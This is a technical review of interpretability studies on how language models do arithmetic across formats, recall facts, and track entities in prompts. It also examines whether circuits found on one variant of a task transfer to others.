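Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, moved an operation instead of a number. They built 3,600 short word problems and compared pairs that required different operations. For example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 in one problem and eats 3 in the other. In an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, information about the operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14, and the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16. The MLPs began calculating in layer 18.

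The researchers then took an activation from a problem whose answer was x − y and inserted it into one that called for 5 + 3, which changed the answer from 8 to 2. The source problem contained no numbers, so it couldn't have supplied the 2. This is better evidence than the repair experiment that the model can apply the same calculation to information from differently written problems, although both prompts were word problems.

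### A route that fails on stories and code

The information still has to reach the last token before the neurons there can use it. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the smallest amount of communication between tokens that would let Llama-3-8B do arithmetic. They developed the following restrictions on sums of three numbers:

1. Through layer 14, no token receives information about the other numbers in the prompt. The researchers replace each token's activation with its average over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The token "25" therefore still represents 25.
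2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to all the others.
3. In the remaining layers, the last token has to finish the calculation with the information it already has.

Every token could also attend to the marker at the start of the text, because removing that connection ruined performance. Under these restrictions, the model could still add three numbers. Accuracy was still 95.5 percent after the 59 least important of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were removed, and three of the remaining heads each attended to a different number.

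Mamidanna and colleagues then tested the same restrictions on two-number problems in other formats. They define faithfulness as the restricted model's accuracy on problems that the full model answers correctly.

| Format | Example | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | 25 + 7 = | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| Phrase | The sum of 25 and 7 is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
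| Question | What is the sum of 25 and 7? | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | If you add 25 to 7, you will get | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Story | John has 25 cookies. Jane has 7 cookies. Together they have | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python | a = 25; b = 7; print(a + b) # should print | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The full model solved more than 99 percent of the stories and Python problems, so these failures come from the restrictions. The restrictions did no harm to "The sum of 25 and 7 is", so wording alone doesn't explain the failures. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that solving stories and code requires components that the restricted model lacks.

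In Cheng and colleagues' word problems, the operation reached the last token in layers 13 and 14, where the restricted model has only averages, so the restricted model may be missing this step. But if Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over prompts from a single story template, as they did for bare sums, the average would keep the operation, which is the same in every prompt, and remove information that depends on the numbers. In that case, the full model may copy such information to other tokens before layer 15, for example from "25" to the variable "a" or to "cookies". To test this, a researcher could restore the original activation at one of those tokens and check whether the correct answers return.

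A score near zero doesn't prove that the model uses a completely different route. Four other ways of blocking early communication all scored zero even on the original sums, probably because they gave later layers inputs unlike those in normal use. The averaging method avoids this problem on sums but might not on stories and code.

### Numbers written as words

Stories and code can keep their numbers as numerals, but de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also tested numbers written as words in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written as numerals and as words in English, Spanish and Italian. The problem "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English and "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa" in Italian. Each prompt began with one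 solved example in the same format.

To find the neurons involved, they paired each problem with a version that had its signs reversed, such as 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both, right or wrong, and estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last token contributed to the model preferring the original problem's answer over the reversed problem's. The top 1 percent of neurons formed the circuit for that format.

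| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

The overlap is Jaccard similarity over neurons. Two random selections of 1 percent of the neurons would score about 0.005, so all three overlaps are well above chance. But two circuits of equal size share only about a quarter of their neurons at a score of 0.145, and about an eighth at 0.069. In every model, English had the highest overlap, followed by Spanish and then Italian. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate, though 13 models is a small sample.

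To predict whether a model would solve a given problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the numeral circuit's neurons, a total they call loading. Loading correlated positively with correctness in most cases, and the correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. The models almost never gave the right answer when loading was low, and did better but still often failed when it was high.

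This asymmetry makes failure easier to predict than success, partly because failure is common in the verbal formats. For Italian, always predicting failure would be right about 93 percent of the time for the median model. High loading also doesn't mean the circuit has the right numbers. If a model read "forty-four" as 40, the usual neurons could add 22 correctly and produce 62.

Loading only estimates a causal effect, so the researchers also patched the numeral circuit directly. They ran each model on the problem with reversed signs, inserted the circuit's activations from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference moved back toward its original answer. Larger shifts were correlated with more correct answers in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlation was statistically significant in 32. It was much weaker for random neurons.

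In Llama-3.1-8B, loading matched or outperformed two probes trained on 2,000 other numeral problems at predicting which problems the model would solve. The strongest alternative predictor was entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers.

| Format | Variance in correctness explained by loading | Explained by entropy |
|---|---|---|
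| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy is also easier to compute, since it needs only one ordinary run of the model. It is the better choice for someone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer. But adding loading to the other measures still improved the predictions, so loading contains some information that entropy does not.

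The way a model reads digits can cause similar failures. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) changed the script of the digits and left the rest of the prompt in English. Arithmetic performance fell by about 66 to 87 percent on average, depending on the model. Performance improved most when the prompt included a key matching the unfamiliar digits to the usual ones. The key doesn't show how to add, so the models could evidently do many of the calculations once they could identify the numbers.

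### Addition in tables and citations

Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses addition features in ordinary text. In 2025, they traced how the model adds 36 and 59, using a substitute network that represents the MLPs' computation with features that are easier to interpret. One group of features produced an estimate near 92. Another computed the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and the two results combined to give 95.

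The researchers then looked for other passages where the feature for 6 and 9 was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which earlier intervals lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The next interval began at minute 6, and the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

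For the citation, the researchers also intervened by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from a sum that ends in 8. The same feature therefore affects the prediction in a text that contains no plus sign and doesn't state one of the two numbers.

These passages are closer to deployment inputs than any of the templates. But the researchers found them by searching for places where the feature was active, so they don't show how often the model fails to use this feature where it is needed. The substitute network can also differ from the model. The model also has to recognize that a citation or a table calls for addition before any of these features can help, and the researchers left that step for future work.

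### Why the results differ

| Study | What changes | What the researchers examine | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form-invariance study | Sum, story or code | Late MLP neurons at the last token | Correct ones, to find the neurons |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Sum, sentence, story or code | Communication between tokens in each layer | Correct ones |
| de Varda and colleagues | Numerals or number words | MLP neurons from all layers at the last token | Right and wrong ones |
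| Anthropic's researchers | Sum, table or citation | Features in a substitute network | Selected examples |

The first two studies examine different stages of the computation. One kept only the shared late neurons but left the early exchange of information between tokens intact, while the other used a restricted model that removed that exchange. The model can therefore depend on the same late neurons for a story as for a bare sum, even if the numbers reach them by another route. Someone who tested only the late neurons would conclude that the circuit transfers, even though the whole path fails almost completely on stories.

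The low overlaps for number words have several causes. The form-invariance study selected the neurons shared by all its formats, so its tests show what those neurons can do, but not how much of each format's circuit they make up. De Varda and colleagues measured that share, and they included earlier layers, where a model is more likely to process the words themselves.

Filtering for correct answers also makes the formats look more alike. In Spanish, the filter would leave the median model with about 18 percent of its problems, and de Varda and colleagues' results suggest that most of these engage the numeral circuit. Without the filter, the Spanish circuit mainly describes how the model reaches wrong answers.

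de Varda and colleagues checked the influence of accuracy by drawing samples from Llama-3.1-8B in which 80 percent of the answers were correct in every format. The circuit from any one format then predicted success in each of the others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Even the Italian circuit predicted which numeral problems the model would solve. But a numeral circuit found only on wrong answers predicted almost nothing about the verbal formats, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11.

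## Factual recall across relations, subjects and phrasings

To complete "England has the capital city of", a model has to recall "London" from its parameters, since the answer isn't in the prompt and can't be calculated from it. Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (England), a relation (has the capital city of) and an attribute (London). The standard account of how models recall facts comes from experiments on about a thousand short English statements per model. Later studies have tested other relations, rarer names, reworded prompts and other languages, but usually only one at a time.

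### From "England" to "London"

On this prompt, the standard account has three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs enrich the subject. They add information about England to the residual stream at the subject's last token, such as its capital, its language and its sports.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt, "of".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" attend to "England" and extract the requested attribute, "London".

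*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence for the first step. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that restores activations instead of removing them. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model tends to stop answering "Seattle". They then restore one activation to its value from a normal run and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

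They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

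Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store facts about subjects, and that any one of those layers could hold any fact. To test this, they rewrote the weights of a single MLP so that the model would associate a subject with a new attribute, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Other researchers later changed facts by editing layers where tracing had not located them, so this result is weaker evidence about storage than it seems.

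Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested all three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. They blocked the last token from attending to certain tokens in a band of neighboring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers.

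They also decoded the subject's vector into its 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers of GPT-2 XL, close to half of these tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Canceling the output of early MLPs reduced that share by about 88 percent, while canceling attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

For the third step, they decoded the output of each attention module at the last token. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's prompts and 76.7 percent of GPT-J's, at least one module ranked the model's answer first. The other prompts don't necessarily contradict the account, because several modules that each favor an answer only weakly could together produce it.

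Enrichment takes several layers, and models can often do it in more than one way. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the layers that the subject's tokens have to pass through. To test a path for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the activations at the layers it skipped with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, then checked whether the model still answered "German". On 2,000 prompts per model, the necessary path averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial vector as one step. In about 80 percent of cases, they also found a second path, longer and deeper than the first. They don't know whether the models use these second paths in normal operation. A circuit that lists only the first path could be right about that path but miss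 another one that works.

### Capitals, fathers and chief executives

How well a simple description of recall works depends heavily on the relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced everything between the enriched subject and the output with one linear map per relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and o is the final vector that determines the model's next token. To get W, the researchers measured how o responds to small changes in s and averaged the results over eight example subjects. These local slopes underestimated the differences between subjects, so they multiplied W by a constant β (2.25 for GPT-J). Faithfulness in this study is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first token.

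The dataset had 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. For 48 percent of the relations, the linear map agreed with GPT-J on most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method the researchers tried got above 6 percent, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. The worst results tended to be on relations whose answers were names of people or companies, and the researchers suspect that these relations have too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

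To check that the model uses the computation the map describes, the researchers inverted the map. For example, they calculated how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet", then made that change in the running model. Such edits worked more often for relations with more faithful maps (correlation 0.84). For about half the relations, then, extraction is close to a linear readout of the subject, while for the rest the model must do something more complicated.

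Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5 percent for capitals to 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They could predict much of this spread without using the relation. For each subject, they estimated which words the model was likely to write after a neutral prompt such as "England is known for", and checked how highly the answer to the real question ranked among them. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A linear map therefore seems to work mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.

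Some scores are high because many answers start with the same token. When OLMo-3-7B had to name a person's university, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without identifying the university.

Recalling relations with several right answers takes a step that the standard account lacks. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied models that list multiple answers to one query. At the last token, attention promotes the subject in the middle layers, then in deeper layers promotes new answers and suppresses those the model has already given.

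### Recall as a sum

In the standard account, the relation selects one attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several components each add to the right answer's logit, and that most of them could not find the answer alone. They used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, with one wording per relation, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. Four kinds of components contribute at the last token:

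- Subject heads attend to the subject and output facts about it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers to it, such as a range of countries, without favoring the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- MLPs mostly promote the same broad set of answers as the relation heads.

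Across the dataset, these four supplied 18, 24, 27 and 30 percent of the right answer's logit. These figures exclude a few components that suppressed it. Pythia-2.8b's runners-up fit this description. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", it ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

The balance changes with the relation. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the logits, leaving its effects on later components in place, and measured how much the loss rose:

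| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

The original losses differ, so the percentages are best compared within a row. Relation heads matter most for countries and hardly at all for macronutrients. Each row covers only 7 to 15 subjects, but differences this large are hard to explain with a single mechanism for all relations.

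If recall is a sum, a small change in wording can change the answer even when most of the components do exactly what they did before. The logits in this example are invented:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

On "The Colosseum is in the country of", Italy leads Rome by 1.0, so it is about 2.7 times as probable. Suppose the relation heads respond only to "country", and the prompt has "nation" instead. Italy drops to 4.0 while Rome stays at 4.5, so the model answers "Rome". A researcher who checked only the subject heads would find them unchanged and might conclude that the mechanism also works on the new prompt. If the subject heads stopped working instead, Italy would lead Spain by 3.5 to 3.0, so the model would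 still answer "Italy", but by a smaller margin.

Nobody knows how often this happens in real models. Chughtai and colleagues listed a comparison of different prompts, including paraphrases, as future work.

### Famous, obscure and ambiguous names

Models recall facts about common topics better than facts about rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured this with scholarly references in 38 models. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the topic's presence in the training data. Where recall was lowest, models fabricated references from a template. Larger models mainly extended recall to less cited work, instead of improving evenly across topics.

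This finding covers only the models' answers, so a model could still use the same mechanism for rare subjects, with weaker signals. The closest evidence about internals is in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). In that study, a linear map described a relation better when the relation's subjects and attributes occurred together more often in the training data, and this held throughout training. The linear readout is therefore partly a description of how models recall well-documented facts.

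Most of the experiments also leave out rare subjects, because they keep only facts that the model gets right. Geva et al., Hernandez et al. and Hochman et al. all required a correct answer, and Chughtai et al. required the correct answer to be among the top ten tokens. In the linear-map study, GPT-J passed this filter on all 16 capitals available for testing, but on only about 183 of nearly 1,000 facts about people's mothers. So the experiments provide little evidence about what the same heads do when a model is about to make up an answer. The arithmetic study by de Varda et al. suggests that this gap matters, since a circuit found only on wrong answers predicted almost nothing about success in other formats.

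Names of several tokens seem to fit the account better, since the model gathers the information for its answer at the name's last token. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues let the last token of the prompt attend to only one token of the name at a time. The model usually gave the same answer when that was the name's last token, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when it was an earlier one.

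The model may not work out the full name before looking up the fact. When Hochman and colleagues tried to decode the complete name from the subject's vector at each step of the necessary path, they succeeded for only 12.9 percent of paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen, though their decoding method could have missed some. Separately, Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B confused obscure actors with better-known people or things that had the same last name. In such cases, all three steps could work normally and the model could still return a fact about the wrong subject.

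### Subject first or relation first

Word order limits which routes the model can use, because no token can attend to later ones. In "England has the capital city of", the subject comes first, so the vector at "England" can't depend on which attribute the prompt asks for. In "The capital of England is", most of the relation comes before the subject, so the vector at "England" can already reflect the word "capital", and enrichment could concentrate on the requested attribute.

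Information can also move the other way, from the subject to the relation, but only when the subject comes first. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words "plays the sport of". Earlier attention heads had moved information about the player to those words. When the researchers blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. In "The capital of England is", the word "capital" comes before "England" and can't receive information about it, so a head that attends only to "capital" couldn't use the subject in this way.

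Three studies compared the two orders:

- Geva and colleagues split their prompts by order. Information about the subject reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. When the relation came first, blocking it did more damage, and the effect was spread over all the layers. They attribute this to the first token of a prompt, which GPT-style models depend on whatever it is.
- *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) tried two templates with the relation first. The relation still took effect before the subject, but the gap between them was smaller and the stages were harder to tell apart.
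- Hochman and colleagues found no strong trend, except that enrichment ended in later layers in Llama when the subject came first. They had few such prompts and consider the sample too small to settle the question.

Subject information therefore transfers late in both orders, but the clear separation between the relation's arrival and the subject's is partly due to the template. The template also limits the evidence on where the relation matters. When *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added noise to the relation instead of the subject in GPT-2 XL, the decisive position was the relation's last token. In those prompts, this was also the last token of the prompt, where all the information has to arrive anyway.

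Swapping the subject and the attribute is a harder change than moving the relation. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A". Chughtai and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that training a model to enrich A and extract B does not train it to get from B to A. They call their evidence indirect.

### Paraphrases, questions and distractions

Hernandez and colleagues made the most direct comparison of phrasings. They fitted a new linear map for each template and got these faithfulness scores in GPT-J:

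| Template | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.84 |
| What is the capital of X? It is the city of | 0.87 |
| X plays the sport of | 0.78 |
| What sport does X play? They play | 0.81 |
| X works professionally as a | 0.41 |
| By profession, X is a | 0.46 |

The scores vary less between wordings than between sets of example subjects, so questions appear to work as well as completions. But each template had its own map, just as each variant has its own native circuit, so the scores don't show that the map for one wording works on another. They show only that each wording has some linear map that works. Each prompt also began with seven solved examples in the same wording, which may have made it clearer what to retrieve than a bare question would. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different test of linearity on four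 datasets and found that rewording the relation did not always have the same effect.

A second experiment by Hernandez and colleagues is closer to a transfer test. They fitted maps on full prompts, then applied them to vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and the maps worked about equally well. The vectors therefore contained the information the maps use even when the prompt didn't mention the relation, which supports the enrichment step.

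Enrichment also survived prompts that ruined the answer. The researchers stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model ranked the true answer first only 2 percent of the time. The linear map, applied to the last mention of the subject, did so 54 percent of the time. The fact was often available at "England", but the output followed the prompt. How often this happens partly depends on the subject. In earlier experiments that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats on more models, the memorized answer won more often for countries that were more frequent in the training data. (The next section takes up how models retrieve facts stated in the prompt.)

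A model can also fail to recall a fact when nothing in the question distracts it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but doesn't recall when asked directly. It suggests that a model can sometimes recall the second kind by first writing out related details, such as a band's early history in Manchester before the venue of its first concert. A deployed model that reasons before it answers may therefore recall a fact from context it wrote itself, which will look little like "X plays the sport of".

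### Other languages and other architectures

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) examined recall in ten languages. As in English, information about the subject reached the last token in later layers, and the model extracted the attribute there. But late MLPs and attention both contributed to extraction, whereas attention had done most of it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The study also moved activations between prompts to see when the language of the answer takes effect. In models built like GPT, information about the relation reached the last token first, then information about the language, and then the model extracted the attribute. In mT5, which has a separate encoder for the prompt, relation and language information arrived in similar layers.

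The study concludes that models represent subjects and relations across languages but extract the answer in a particular language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) instead describes models as finding the answer in a form shared across languages and then converting it into the language of the prompt. From about layer 15 in BLOOM and layer 12 in LLaMA2, the right answer rose in the rankings both in English and in the prompt's language, and the two diverged only later.

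The second study's rankings show which words a layer's vector resembles, not which ones the model uses, so they are weaker evidence than experiments that move activations. However, *Paths Not Taken* (2025) supports the shared form. It describes recall in a space centered on English, followed by translation, and its interventions on this process had the predicted effects. The studies may also disagree because they tested different models. If there is a translation step, the model could make an error there even after correct recall, much as Llama-3.1-8B could add twenty months to October correctly and still fail to name the month.

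Even in English, the roles of MLPs and attention vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs matter most in GPT-style models, but found that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. Hochman and colleagues found broadly similar paths in Llama and Qwen, but they skipped whole layers, so their method couldn't have detected this difference. The late movement of subject information is more general. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found it even in Mamba models, which are not transformers and move information between tokens differently.

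### The same stages, but perhaps not the same heads

The best-supported part of the account is that information about the subject builds up at the end of its name and moves to the last token in later layers. Researchers have seen that movement in both word orders, in several languages and in more than one architecture. The extraction step varies much more from case to case. A linear map describes it for about half the relations, and the mix of subject heads, relation heads and MLPs differs between relations.

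Even the stable part is stable only at a coarse level, since Geva and colleagues blocked five or nine layers at a time and two wordings could use entirely different heads within the same band. Finding the heads for one wording and running them alone on another would settle this, but none of the studies above reports that test. A convenient place to start would be Chughtai and colleagues' ten capitals. A researcher could take the heads that recall "London" after "England has the capital city of", run only those heads on "The capital of England is" and "Which city is England's capital?", and compare them with the heads found on each of those prompts. The subject heads should transfer best, since they respond to England whatever the question is. The relation heads are more likely to fail, because they attend to the words that the paraphrase replaces.

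Longer prompts would need a different method. Chughtai and colleagues attribute each head's contribution to the tokens it attends to, and they warn that this can be misleading when the model has already moved information to intermediate tokens. In a long document that mentions England several times, a head could get "London" from a token that is part of neither the subject nor the relation.

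## Entity tracking, and a count of transfers across four tasks

A model has to get the word "key" from the prompt to complete "The key is in box D and the rose is in box C. Box D contains the", because no memorized fact could tell it what is in box D. Researchers call this task entity tracking or entity binding and have proposed several mechanisms for it. Rai and colleagues counted how often circuits transfer between variants in four tasks, including this one.

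### A circuit that passes on positions

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a circuit for this task in Llama-7B. Their prompts listed seven boxes with random letters as labels. Each object came before its box in the list but after it in the question, so the model couldn't answer by continuing an identical phrase. It got 66 percent right, compared with 14 percent by chance. The circuit has 72 attention heads, which work in four steps:

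1. At the "D" in the list, five heads collect information about that part of the sentence.
2. At the "D" in the question, 20 heads use this information to work out where in the list the pair was.
3. At the last token, seven heads pass this position on.
4. Also at the last token, 40 heads use the position to attend to "key" and copy it to the output.

The evidence that the middle steps carry a position comes from an interchange intervention. The researchers took activations from a prompt that asked about its third box and inserted them into a prompt with different objects and labels that asked about its first box. If the heads carry a position, the model should then name the third object in the second prompt. About 70 percent of the heads in steps 2 and 3 carried positional information.

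The circuit's faithfulness, measured here as its accuracy divided by the model's, was 1.00. This test is lenient, because the researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP intact. The model also has routes to the answer outside the circuit. When the heads from step 4 were removed from both, the model still got 19 percent right, while the circuit got none.

Prakash and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt that supplied the position. The position signal still transferred when they added text, but not when they reversed the order of the object and its box. The transferred position produced the expected object 38 percent of the time when extra words separated the object from its box, and 35 percent when irrelevant text came first. When the prompt read "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C", the rate was 16 percent, the same as when the researchers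 deliberately looked for the object in a wrong position.

### Retrieval by position, by word and by pointer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists. They distinguish three ways a model can retrieve an answer. The positional mechanism finds the answer by its group's position in the list. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself, which an earlier step has already located.

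To separate them, the researchers moved the last token's activation from one prompt into another, along these lines:

- **Source:** Joe likes ale, Ann likes pie, Pete likes jam and Tim likes tea. What does Ann like?
- **Destination:** Ann likes ale, Joe likes jam, Pete likes pie and Tim likes tea. What does Tim like?

Without the swap, the answer to the second prompt is "tea". If the activation carries a position, the answer becomes "jam", because Ann came second in the source. If it carries the name Ann, the answer becomes "ale", and if it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer becomes "pie".

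In lists of 20 groups, the position signal alone determined the answer of Google's Gemma-2 2B when the signal pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the signal there is imprecise but still present. It became less precise as the number of groups grew, and padding short lists to the same number of tokens as longer ones did not reproduce this effect.

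The model supplements position mainly with the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its group, and with the reflexive mechanism when it comes first. Attention only runs backward, so in "The key is in box D", the token "key" can't contain any information about box D, and the model can't find "key" by searching for "D". But the token "D" can hold a pointer back to "key". Prompts like this one should therefore depend on position and pointers.

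The researchers then fitted a formula to the model's output after such swaps. The score of the answer in group i is

score_i = w_pos × N(i; P, σ) + w_lex × [i = L] + w_ref × [i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the three mechanisms point to, and each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve around P that is wider for groups in the middle. The formula's output had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly. When the answer came first in its group, dropping the lexical term lowered the score only to 0.94, while dropping the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69.

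These swaps make the mechanisms point to different answers. In an ordinary prompt they all point to the same one, so the 20 percent describes what the model relies on, not how often it is right. The mixture of mechanisms stayed the same when Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose randomly among 12 phrasings for each group, and it changed little when filler sentences made the prompt up to ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the position signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first group. The filler contained nothing to track, so a real document with many people and objects would be a harder test.

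The mixture also depends on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text retrieved information mainly by position, while a model also trained on images retrieved it mainly by matching content, even when both received text.

### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A search that averages over a whole dataset could combine such mechanisms into one circuit. To test whether a faithfulness score would reveal this, Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on a deliberate mix of 600 prompts, half of them additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half entity-tracking prompts with two boxes. They kept the top 5 percent of edges and scored the circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

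| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity tracking | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does as well as or better than both. Of its edges, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-tracking circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The search had joined two largely separate sets of edges, so a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. The scores of 0.92 and 0.70 give no sign of this.

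The result held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that the researchers tested with this search method. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. But with ordinary edge attribution patching, the circuit found on a mix of addition and entity tracking scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity tracking, so the search had mostly dropped entity tracking. The proportions of the mix also matter. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mix of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences matched a dedicated indirect-object circuit only once indirect-object sentences made up 40 percent of the data. A circuit might therefore look faithful on average while including little of what the model uses for a rare kind of prompt.

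### The count of 136 pairs

The same problem can arise within a task if a model handles its variants differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks and found a circuit for each in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, except where a model did a task badly. They compared only pairs of variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of boxes, the wording or the kind of label. As before, an imported circuit fails if it falls short of the native one by more than the noise from resampling the test prompts.

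| Task | Variants | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity tracking | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but when each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 attempts succeeded. These totals mostly reflect entity tracking, which accounts for 101 of the pairs, and 98 of those compare only seven list lengths and eight positions in two models. In the other three tasks together, 15 of 35 pairs transferred both ways.

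In sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform, the model continues a repeated list of names. The circuits for this task transferred in every pair, but the three variants differed only in how much of the list the model has to match. Addition also did better than the table suggests. None of its imported circuits fell short by more than about 0.03, which is enough to count as a failure because the scores vary so little. The addition variants were bare sums and plain questions, without the stories and code on which Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model had failed.

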